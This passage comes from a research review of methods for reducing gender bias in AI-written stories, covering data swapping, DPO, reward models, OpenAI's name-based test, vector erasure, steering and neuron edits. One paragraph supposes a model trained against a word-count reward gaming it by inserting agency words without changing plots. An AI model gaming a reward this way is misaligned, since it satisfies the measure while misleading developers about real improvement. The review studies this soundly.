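No published study appears to have made that comparison for stories. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) examines how reasoning affects bias in AI-generated programs that make decisions about people, but writing such programs is a different task from writing stories. The reduction that Apsel and Jones found can't replace a test on stories, because short bias tests have predicted bias in longer writing so poorly.

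The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers would give a model such as Claude Opus 4.1 matched prompts about daughters and sons, with reasoning on and off, and check whether reasoning shrinks the difference between the daughters' and sons' stories. By the earlier estimate, detecting the average difference in agency words takes about 470 stories each for daughters and sons. Detecting whether reasoning halves that difference would take about eight times as many, because the effect is half the size, which quadruples the number, and researchers would be comparing two differences instead of measuring one, which doubles it. That makes about 3,800 stories for each combination of gender and reasoning setting, or 15,000 in all, less than a quarter of the number that Muthukumarana and colleagues generated for their audit.

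## What does changing the training data or the training reward achieve?

Instead of instructing a model on every request, developers can change the model itself by training it on different text or by changing which answers the training rewards. Both reduce gender bias on many tests, and the strongest evidence, from OpenAI, includes requests for stories. But most of the tests use single sentences or questions, and researchers have rarely checked whether a retrained model portrays girls and boys more similarly.

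### Swapping the gender words

In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers copy the training text, replace each gendered word in the copy with its counterpart, and train the model on both versions. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, give the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe". The copy changes "he" to "she", so the model sees a female doctor with a syringe as often as a male one.

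For stories, the idea is attractive because nobody has to list the stereotypes in advance. Suppose the training text contains 100 stories about girls, 60 of them with a garden, and 100 stories about boys, 30 of them with a garden. Swapping the genders adds 100 stories about boys with 60 gardens and 100 about girls with 30. The rates are then

P(garden | girl) = (60 + 30) / 200 = 0.45
P(garden | boy) = (30 + 60) / 200 = 0.45

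Adding a gender-swapped copy of each story to the training data gives girls and boys equal rates of maps, long hair and every other detail in the stories, including those no researcher thought to count. The invented stories about Mira and Tom, for example, would gain copies about a kind boy with long brown hair and a girl who drew her own map, and both would still work as bedtime stories.

In practice, the program balances only the words on a fixed list. If the list has "she" but no first names, the copy is about a boy called Mira, and the model can go on associating "Mira" with gardens. A simple program will also produce some ungrammatical sentences, because "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him".

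Other gender-swapped sentences are grammatical but implausible. For example, a history of Henry VIII becomes one about a queen called Henry with six husbands, and a local news story describes a man giving birth. This is probably less of a problem in fiction, because there are no facts about an invented character to contradict. Even so, swapping can at most give girls and boys the same portrayal, which is the average of how each was portrayed before.

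### Early results on dialogue and GPT-2

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, tried the method on conversations from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. Crowd workers had invented the characters, written a short self-description for each and acted out the conversations. They created about 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones, and the descriptions mentioned men nearly three times as often as women. The descriptions include a daughter who spends most of her time on household chores and a farmer's wife who enjoys looking after the animals. Three annotators checked the descriptions for offensive content, and none objected to either.

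The imbalance was worse in the replies of a model trained on the conversations. Even when the only gendered words in the human reply were female, the model used male ones nearly 78% of the time. One of its replies gave the speaker the name Abigail and the role of king.

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to swap gendered words, although their list lacked some that are common in the game, such as "hag" and "wench". The second was to pay crowd workers to rewrite characters by hand, invent new ones and hold new conversations. The researchers asked for diverse characters and gave a female adventurer as an example, but the workers still invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers left those men out. The third remedy was to label each reply in the training data according to whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither. The researchers could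 then use these labels to request any of the four kinds of reply.

The three remedies worked best together. When the combined model was set to avoid gendered words, people found it harder to guess the speaker's gender than with the original model, but found the conversations just as engaging. These tests mostly measure who appears in the conversations. Dinan and colleagues point out that balancing mentions of women and men is not enough, because the descriptions of the women may still be sexist.

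Meade and colleagues compared five methods and got less encouraging results for swapping. They trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia sentences with the gender words swapped, then measured how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence or phrase to one that reversed the stereotype. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference. GPT-2's score rose from 62.65% to 64.02% on one test and stayed at 56.87% on another. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from 30.2 to 35.3. BERT, a model that fills gaps in sentences, did slightly better, with its two scores falling by 0.67 and 1.14 points.

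These scores are also flawed because a model that chose at random would get a perfect 50%. A retrained model can therefore seem less biased just because it has become worse at language. Meade and colleagues add that such tests can detect bias but can't prove that a model is free of it. The most reliable method in their comparison was Schick and colleagues' method, which adjusts word probabilities while the model writes, without retraining it.

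After further training on practical tasks, the debiased models did about as well as the originals. Meade and colleagues suspect that this training helps a model relearn useful information that the debiasing removed. If so, the model might relearn the stereotypes too. Post-training could then undo a developer's earlier corrections to the original training text.

### More natural swaps

Newer work tries to make the swapped text less artificial. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, add two steps to the usual method:

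1. They swap the gender words in news commentary.
2. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrites each swapped sentence with more context, so that it reads more like ordinary text.
3. They discard the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the small model they want to debias.
4. They train the small model on the rest.

The table shows the results for GPT-2. The stereotype score is best at 50, and the language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful phrase above a meaningless one.

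| Training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swapping and rewriting | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Rewriting recovered most of the language ability lost through plain swapping and slightly improved the stereotype score. Plain swapping lowered the stereotype score here, but it had raised GPT-2's score in the comparison by Meade and colleagues. The two teams used different training text, and the method may be sensitive to that.

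Parihar and colleagues also looked at the 20 gendered words that GPT-2 ranked most likely to come next in sentences from the stereotype test. Before training, the most common result was 13 female words and seven male ones. Either kind of swapping changed this only slightly, to about 12 and eight.

In stories, the rewriting step may add new stereotypes after the swap has removed others. Llama 3 8B is one of the models whose bedtime stories Rooein and colleagues found to be stereotyped, so when it adds context to a sentence about a female doctor, it could give her a warm smile and a gentle voice. Parihar and colleagues also retrained only small models, with at most about a billion parameters, and didn't test them on stories.

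*Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023) comes closer to fiction by swapping the genders in a collection of fairy tales with comprehension questions. Models did worse on questions about the swapped tales, but improved after training on both versions. In a small case study, a model also wrote new fairy tales from prompts based on either the original or the swapped stories. The tales from swapped prompts emphasized character traits more and physical traits less. This result is promising, but it comes from changing the prompt and doesn't show that training on swapped tales would have the same effect.

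### Good examples or preferred answers?

Developers can also write the kind of text they want and train the model to imitate it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation instead uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) applied it to gender, racial and religious bias, with the less biased text as the preferred answer in each pair. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained in the same way to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning.

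The usual version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. It doesn't require the preferred answer to become likely. If its probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 while the other stays the same, and β is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The model will still almost never give that answer.

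*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared the two methods on descriptions of people at work. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. A sentence passed if it contained at least one of ten agentic words, such as "confident", and at least one of ten communal words, such as "caring". Mahesh fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 750 balanced sentences, and separately trained it with DPO on 750 pairs in which the preferred sentence was balanced and the other was not. After fine-tuning, 99.87% of the model's sentences passed. After DPO, only about 4.5% passed, and two-thirds contained no word from either list.

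Mahesh concludes that preferences can't teach a model to combine two qualities, and extends this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The formula supports only the weaker conclusion that training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't guarantee the combination. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and is scored on them, so rewarding only sentences with both kinds of word would favour those sentences, provided the model already wrote some.

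The comparison between fine-tuning and DPO was also uneven. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was four times higher for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning examples came from 18 templates filled with the same 20 words that the test counted. The near-perfect score therefore shows that a model can learn a formula very well. A story that calls every character "confident and caring" would also pass, even if the boy still solves the problem and the girl still waits for help. None of the test sentences specified a gender, so the study doesn't show whether the model would treat women and men equally.

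### Training on moral verdicts about stories

Wei, Abdullah and Huang (2025) used stories as training material in *Mitigating Gender Bias via Fostering Exploratory Thinking in LLMs*. They had a model write pairs of morally ambiguous stories that differed only in the protagonist's gender, then asked it whether the protagonist had acted morally. In one pair, a programmer with a deadline approaching waits for a team leader who is always late. The model judged waiting immoral when the programmer was a man, Alex, because he should have taken charge, but moral when the programmer was a woman, Ava, because it showed commitment to teamwork. The model apparently expected agency from the man and communion from the woman.

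The researchers kept the pairs with conflicting verdicts and had the model write a judgement of each story that covered both the good and bad sides of the decision. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to give these judgements, using fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. For comparison, they tried a form of counterfactual augmentation in which each story appeared once with its own verdict and once with the verdict from the other story in its pair.

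The table shows the number of conflicting verdicts on 908 new story pairs, the gap on a pronoun test, and the score on a general knowledge test. The pronoun gap is the difference in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that break them.

| Model and training | Conflicting verdicts | Pronoun gap | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 136 | 41.3 | 65.8 |
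| Llama, fine-tuning | 61 | 22.6 | 65.2 |
| Llama, DPO | 145 | 29.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama, both | 76 | 18.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama, swapped verdicts | 73 | 10.7 | 64.9 |
| Mistral, none | 80 | 20.5 | 58.8 |
| Mistral, fine-tuning | 71 | 8.0 | 56.8 |
| Mistral, DPO | 77 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
| Mistral, both | 0 | 3.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral, swapped verdicts | 77 | 4.6 | 53.6 |

Fine-tuning on balanced judgements gave the best results overall. It more than halved the number of Llama's conflicting verdicts, with little loss of general knowledge. It also narrowed the pronoun gap, although the training examples did not directly address it. DPO alone hardly changed the number of conflicting verdicts.

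Mistral's zero, apparently the best result, is also what a model would score if it gave the same verdict on every story. Mistral's average score on the same pronoun sentences fell from 42.2 to 31.2, and after training on swapped verdicts it fell to 26.0. Part of the smaller gap therefore comes from doing worse on the sentences that fit the stereotype, a problem shared by a model that picks sentences at random.

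These tests measure how a model judges, interprets and answers questions, not how it writes. Wei and colleagues made the observation most relevant to fiction while preparing their data. When they told a model to write the same story twice and change only the protagonist's gender, it sometimes produced substantially different plots. They discarded those pairs because they needed identical scenarios. Some of the differences were probably due to chance, but research on bias in stories would benefit from knowing whether the rest followed a pattern.

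### The bias inside the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate program trained on people's choices between answers. The reward model can also have a gender bias.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports tests on five strong reward models whose training data partly overlapped. The models did not share a direction of gender bias, so the bias seems to depend more on the individual training run than on the data. One of them, ARMORM-8B, was almost perfectly neutral on a test with pronouns and occupations, but on another test it had the strongest preference of the five for stereotyped sentences. A developer who used only the first test would have chosen it as the fairest.

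Even an unbiased reward model scores one answer at a time, so, like a human rater, it would not mark down Mira's story. DPO has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which answer in each pair is less biased.

A developer could instead score whole batches of stories and lower the reward when the daughters' stories differ too much from the sons'. The result would depend heavily on how the difference is measured. If the reward counted agency words, the model could add "bold" and "determined" to stories about girls without changing the plots. Counts of agency words matched readers' judgements poorly in the audit by Muthukumarana and colleagues, so the score could improve without readers noticing any difference.

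### OpenAI's test on real requests

The best evidence that post-training reduces gender bias in practice comes from Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI. ChatGPT sometimes knows a user's name, either because its Memory feature has saved it or because the user has entered it in a profile called Custom Instructions. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers tested whether the name affected the answers:

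1. GPT-4o sorted about 11.4 million real opening messages by task. Around 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a story, debugging code or drafting a cover letter. The researchers kept 1.1 million.
2. The model under test answered each message again, as if it came from users with typically female and typically male names. Two names of each kind gave four pairs of answers per message.
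3. GPT-4o, whose gender ratings agreed well with people's, graded each pair for harmful stereotypes, and the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed ones.

Eloundou and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, and they found no significant difference in the quality of the answers. Stories had the highest rate of any task, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1% for the others. The researchers note that open-ended tasks give a model the most freedom, so it makes sense that stories would show more bias than corrections to code.

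The researchers also used GPT-4o to compare stories by GPT-4o mini for differences that are not necessarily harmful. The percentages below show how often the story written in response to the woman's name had more of a feature. Ties are split evenly, so 50% means no difference.

| Feature of the story | Woman's name |
|---|---|
| Female pronouns for the main character | 52.7% |
| More emotions | 52.1% |
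| Simpler names | 51.8% |
| Whimsical elements | 51.6% |
| More dramatic tone | 49.2% |
| Slightly darker tone | 48.2% |

These differences are small, and GPT-4o's judgements matched people's less closely for such features than for stereotypes. But the extra emotion in stories written for women is consistent with the research on characters, and here the only cue to gender was the user's name.

To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, the researchers compared earlier and final versions of four models on 19 of the tasks, including stories, poems and recommendation letters. The earlier versions had already been through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The final versions had less bias on every task, by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. Based on a line fitted through all the results, the remaining bias was about a fifth of its earlier level (slope 0.21, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.24).

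The change could be large. In one example, a user asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told "Anthony" that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The stereotype disappeared in this case because the model had learned to answer the question.

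This is stronger evidence than the other studies offer because the requests were real, the models were widely used, and the researchers compared versions of the same models. But it doesn't show which part of the later training helped, and Eloundou and colleagues say other measures taken after the supervised stage may have contributed.

### Why a fair answer to the user can still be a biased story

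The OpenAI study compares the stories given to users with different names, so it doesn't detect stereotypes that appear in both. If Melissa and Anthony each ask for a story about a brother and sister, and both get one in which the brother explores while the sister comforts a fox cub, the score is zero because the name made no difference.

A model can also avoid bias about the user by ignoring the name. Names from Custom Instructions came with a note that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. In the comparison of training stages, only GPT-3.5 Turbo received names this way, but all four models may have learned during reinforcement learning that a stored name seldom matters. Ignoring the name doesn't help with "a bedtime story for my daughter", where the child's gender is part of the request and the model has to use it.

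The score also leaves out small differences, because GPT-4o had instructions not to count them. A difference of half an agency word between two stories would certainly be minor, so a rate of harmful stereotypes below 1% is compatible with the differences that Muthukumarana and colleagues found in tens of thousands of bedtime stories. One of the models that wrote stereotyped stories was GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that had also been through post-training.

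The same distinction helps explain why other studies of post-training seem to disagree with OpenAI's. Zhao and colleagues found that post-training left implicit associations about the same, and Sun and colleagues found that it strengthened some racial ones. Both teams put the groups in the task and made the model choose between them, whereas OpenAI's task didn't require the model to take gender into account.

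Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had added internal evaluations as a result of the study, to track these biases and reduce them further. They also published the text that passes Custom Instructions to the models, so outside researchers can run similar tests with their own prompts. A developer could test how stories portray girls and boys by keeping the user's name fixed and running matched prompts about daughters and sons before and after reinforcement learning. The grader would need different instructions so that it compares what the two children do in the stories instead of looking only for harmful stereotypes.

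## Can gender bias be removed from a model's internal representations?

Some researchers look for gender in the numbers a model computes and edit those numbers directly. Retraining, by contrast, changes a model's behavior without showing where the model represents a stereotype. Direct edits can prevent a simple classifier from detecting gender and lower scores on short bias tests, but stereotyped associations tend to remain, and an experiment on bedtime stories found no reliable effect. Removing all gender information would also be a mistake, because a model has to represent a child as a daughter to write "she". Ideally, an edit would keep the link between "daughter" and "she" while removing the stereotyped link between "daughter" and "garden".

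### Subtracting gender from a word

The idea of removing gender bias from internal representations comes from work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represented words in language software before today's models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

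This suggests that gender is a direction in the space of vectors. The simplest way to find it is to subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scale the result to length one, which gives a vector g. The gender component of a word x is then x·g, the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and this formula removes it:

x′ = x − (x·g)g

In an invented example with three numbers per word, "she" is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.8, 0, 0.6). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.6, 0, 0), so g is (1, 0, 0). If "nurse" is (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), its gender component is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × g leaves (0, 0.8, 0.1).

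| Word | Before | Gender component | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.6 | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| engineer | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8) | −0.5 | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |

After the edit, none of the three words leans towards "she" or "he". But the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, went from 0.98 to 0.99. The similarity between "nurse" and "engineer" rose only from −0.10 to 0.25. Anyone who knows that receptionists are stereotypically women could still guess the stereotype about nurses from these similarities.

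Bolukbasi and colleagues edited only words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", and left gendered words such as "queen" unchanged. They also knew about indirect bias. In their vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both had female associations. After their correction, "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse" were no longer among the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of a scale from "softball" to "football", but "bookkeeper" still was.

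Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias survived the correction. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased of the supposedly neutral words and had a program sort their vectors into two groups by similarity, with no information about gender. The groups matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected vectors guessed the original bias of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the correction. A second method, which gathers gender into one number during training so that users can delete it, did no better, with a classifier accuracy of 96.5%.

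Deleting the gender direction left "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's bias but does not determine it, so deleting the direction mostly hides the bias.

Some of the remaining similarity isn't prejudice. Nurses and caregivers both look after people, and Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" belong together for reasons unrelated to men. So the 92.5% figure doesn't measure how much stereotyping is left, but it does show that the associations behind implicit bias need not depend on the word "she". "Hero" was among the most male-biased words in the news vectors, and Rooein and colleagues found that it was also one of the words most closely tied to sons in bedtime stories.

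### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeated the removal many times:

1. Train a linear classifier, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights, to guess gender from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing.

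After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions that the classifiers had found lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten that people had chosen, such as the difference between "mother" and "father", lowered it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, many of them too subtle for people to think of.

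The method also did well on some of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. Female-biased and male-biased words no longer formed separate groups, and women's and men's names no longer had significant associations with family and careers. But a small neural network, which can combine numbers in more complicated ways than a linear classifier, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Occupations also kept most of their stereotyped neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

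Later mathematical work made the repetition unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can't improve on a constant guess, by the usual measures of error, exactly when the groups have the same average vector. It also gives a formula for making the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the overall average, W rescales the data so that the numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the part that separates the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If there are two groups and the data average zero and need no rescaling, the formula becomes the projection above, with g as the direction between the two groups' averages.

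*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two groups, the formula removes at most one direction, which seems to contradict the claim about dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) largely resolves the conflict by showing that one projection based on the averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and disturbed the other relationships between words less. So the large number of rounds was partly a product of the method, and doesn't by itself show how widely gender is spread.

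Gender can still remain in patterns that averages miss. Suppose a model represents daughters as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and sons as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so the formula removes nothing. But a program can identify the gender every time by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign, and language models can combine numbers this way too.

Gender is also likely to be represented in many places in a model because a word like "daughter" changes the odds of certain names, pronouns, clothes, hobbies and family words. Each of these helps the model predict text, so training encourages it to represent all of them, and removing one still leaves information about gender in the others.

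Gender bias can return when a classifier is retrained on representations from which gender has been removed. *LEACE* used BERT's vectors for biographies to predict people's professions, and measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession. Removing gender from the vectors lowered the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158.

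A likely explanation is that the averages were equal for women and men overall but not within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among the nurses alone. Similarly, a model's vectors for daughters and sons might have the same average over all requests but differ in stories about animals or school.

### Steering present models

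Language models no longer give each word one fixed vector. The activation for "nurse" depends on the words before it and changes from layer to layer, so researchers have to edit activations while the model runs, using a direction called a steering vector. The mathematics is closely related to that of the older work, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of the *LEACE* formula.

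Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, found gender vectors in eight open models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences about people and asked for the person's gender. For each sentence they subtracted the probability of a male answer from the probability of a female one. They then compared the average activations for the two kinds of sentence, giving more weight to the clearer cases, and took the difference as the direction v. To steer the model, they changed each activation h to

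h′ = h + λ(h·v)v

where v has length one. With λ = −1, this is the projection formula again.

The bias score is the typical size of the difference between the female and male probabilities, so 0 means no difference. It fell in all eight models, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Not all of this reduction reflects less stereotyping, because the researchers had replaced the gendered words in only half of the sentences. If a sentence says "she", "female" is the correct answer, so a score near zero partly means that the model can no longer identify the gender a sentence states. Such a model might use the wrong pronouns when it writes a story.

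The vector also transferred imperfectly to a new task. Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen 1.8B to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. Most of the activations measured as more female on the vector than the model's answers were, so steering undercorrected the male-biased answers. Steering worked better after the researchers shifted the activations by an average taken from the new task and raised the strength to λ = −1.5. At λ = −2 the model's biases reversed, as expected from the formula, because subtracting a component twice flips its sign. Anyone who steers stories this way would probably have to adjust the method on stories first.

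Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, looked for a direction between stereotyped and less stereotyped answers instead of one between female and male. They made 300 pairs of prompts about gender. The two prompts in each pair had the same multiple-choice question but different answers, and the researchers took the main direction in which the activations differed. They added this direction to the activations of Mistral 7B and compared the results with those from instructing the model to be fair and from fine-tuning it on the same questions. Higher scores are better in every column.

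| Method | Questions about gender | Stereotyped sentences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| Instruction | 56.3 | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.5 | 72.6 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 67.0 | 62.5 | 46.8 |

Steering improved the answers about gender by 14 points and lowered the general knowledge score by about 4 points, averaged over vectors for eight kinds of bias. Fine-tuning did better on the sentence test but nearly halved the knowledge score. The gender questions were of the same kind as those used to produce the vector, so steering's gain of 4.3 points on the unfamiliar sentence test better indicates how well the effect generalizes. Many of the questions also have "can't answer" as the right choice, which a model can learn to choose more often, but it has no such option when writing a story.

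### Editing individual neurons

A neuron in a language model is a unit that responds to certain patterns in an activation and adds to the result. If a few neurons produced most of the gender bias, switching them off would be more precise than steering a whole layer.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) traced how Llama 7B completes "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". Among the model's possible next words, "woman" ranked 15th and "man" 109th for the nurse, while "man" ranked 4th and "woman" 189th for the guard. Some neurons had opposite effects for the two jobs. One in layer 11 had a positive value for the nurse, which raised the odds of words such as "herself" and "actress", and a slightly negative value for the guard.

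Other neurons important to these predictions supported the model's general abilities and were not specific to gender. They responded to the marker at the start of the text. When Yu and Ananiadou set just two of them to zero, reading comprehension fell from 63.5% to 31.5%, arithmetic fell from 51.9% to 7.5%, and the edited model answered "3+5=" with 1.

To avoid such damage, they selected 150 neurons that mattered for gendered predictions, excluded those tied to the start marker, and switched off the 50 whose removal most reduced bias without harming arithmetic. The table compares this with fine-tuning and with an earlier method that chooses 50 neurons by their influence on predictions. A higher stereotype score is better, as is a smaller gap between paired sentences about women and men.

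| Edit to Llama 7B | Stereotype score | Gap between sentences | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Careful selection | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Selection by influence | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The careful edit preserved the model's abilities but removed only about 15% of the gap between sentences. The edit that scored best on stereotypes left the model barely able to handle reading or arithmetic. In Vicuna 7B, another crude method of choosing neurons cut the gap from 1.16 to 0.13, but accuracy on science questions fell from 73.2% to 22.8%. An edited model, like a retrained one, can get a better bias score just by becoming worse at language.

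In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), You, Nikeghbal and Diesner looked for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They picked neurons that were much more active for one kind of sentence than for the other two. Then they asked each model to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons for the other two. They report more precise control over gendered words than two earlier methods gave, with stable output.

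This kind of rewriting is useful for changing "he" to "they" or "actress" to a neutral term, but it doesn't fix biased portrayal, because it has to keep the sentence's meaning. For example, if it turned Mira into a boy, he would still have long hair and wait for the fox's mother.

The two teams that studied Llama 3.1 8B also found gender in different layers. You et al. looked for neurons that respond to gendered sentences and found most of them in the first three layers, with a small rise near the end. Cyberey et al. looked for a direction that predicts the model's answer about gender and got their best steering vector from layer 25 of 32. These results are compatible because the teams were looking for different things, but they are a reason to doubt that gender has a single location where someone could remove it.

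None of these four teams tested its method on stories. Cyberey and colleagues measured next words, pronouns and job titles. Siddique and colleagues used questions and sentence tests, and Yu and Ananiadou scored sentences. The fourth team, You and colleagues, limited each output to 64 tokens, which is barely enough for the story about Mira.

### Swapping a daughter for a son inside the model

Muthukumarana and colleagues used stories in their experiment on Llama 3.2 3B. Their classifier could tell daughters from sons almost perfectly from the model's activation at the end of the prompt, across 393 combinations of country and storyteller. It did so for countries absent from its training data, and at layers 7, 14 and 21 of the model's 28.

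They then tried to use the same activations to predict how much the wording of the daughters' and sons' stories would differ in a given context, but the predictions were not clearly better than those made without the activations.

For the main experiment, they chose 12 countries and eight storytellers, which makes 96 matched contexts. In each context the model wrote five stories under each of six conditions:

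- the daughter prompt and the son prompt, both without changes
- each prompt with the activation from the other one in place of its own
- each prompt with a random change of the same size as the swap

That makes 2,880 stories per layer. The random changes are an essential control because almost any change to an activation can alter a story. Comparing against them shows whether putting the activation from a daughter's prompt into a son's prompt has an effect that a random change of equal size does not.

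The unchanged stories were clearly biased, with sons getting 4.83 more agency words per 1,000 than daughters (95% interval 2.97 to 6.63) and 8.99 fewer communion words (6.68 to 11.19). If the swapped activation accounted for the whole difference, each swap should have shifted the story's word rates by about that much towards the other gender's. The table shows what happened instead, as the rate after the swap minus the rate after the random change.

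| Measure and swap | If it carried everything | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, son prompt with daughter activation | −4.83 | +0.62 | −1.03 | −0.28 |
| Agency, daughter prompt with son activation | +4.83 | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.66 |
| Communion, son prompt with daughter activation | +8.99 | −0.90 | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| Communion, daughter prompt with son activation | −8.99 | +1.39 | −0.11 | +1.12 |

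None of the 12 results differed reliably from zero, and the smallest p-value after correction for 12 tests was 0.744. Only four went in the expected direction. The result closest to significance was a rise in communion when a daughter's prompt received a son's activation, which is the opposite of what the stereotype predicts.

This result doesn't rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely. Based on the limits of the 95% intervals, a single swap could have accounted for at most about half of the difference in agency and about a fifth of the difference in communion.

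### Why readable information may have no effect

A classifier can read information from an activation even if the model doesn't use it at that point. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for daughters and −1 for sons, and the model's score for the word "garden" is three times the second. A classifier can identify the gender perfectly from the first number, but switching that number's sign wouldn't change the score for "garden". Only an intervention can show this, because the classifier's accuracy is the same whether or not the model uses the number.

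Real models show the same mismatch. *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. BERT's predictions worsened most when the information was removed from layer 11, although classifiers had read it best in earlier layers.

In the bedtime stories, though, the child's gender must affect the output somehow, because the matched prompts differed in nothing else. One route is the word "daughter" or "son", which the swap at the end of the prompt left in place. Another is the story itself, which gives the model new gender clues after the swap, once it has written "she" or a girl's name.

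Changing activations at other sites may work better. Sun and colleagues changed the activations at the ambiguous words themselves to make a model more aware of race, and its bias fell. Muthukumarana and colleagues also warn that the activation they swapped may have contained much besides gender. They tested only one model, with three billion parameters, and a larger one might determine more of the plot before it starts writing. They also measured only word counts, so they could have missed a change in who rescues the fox cub.

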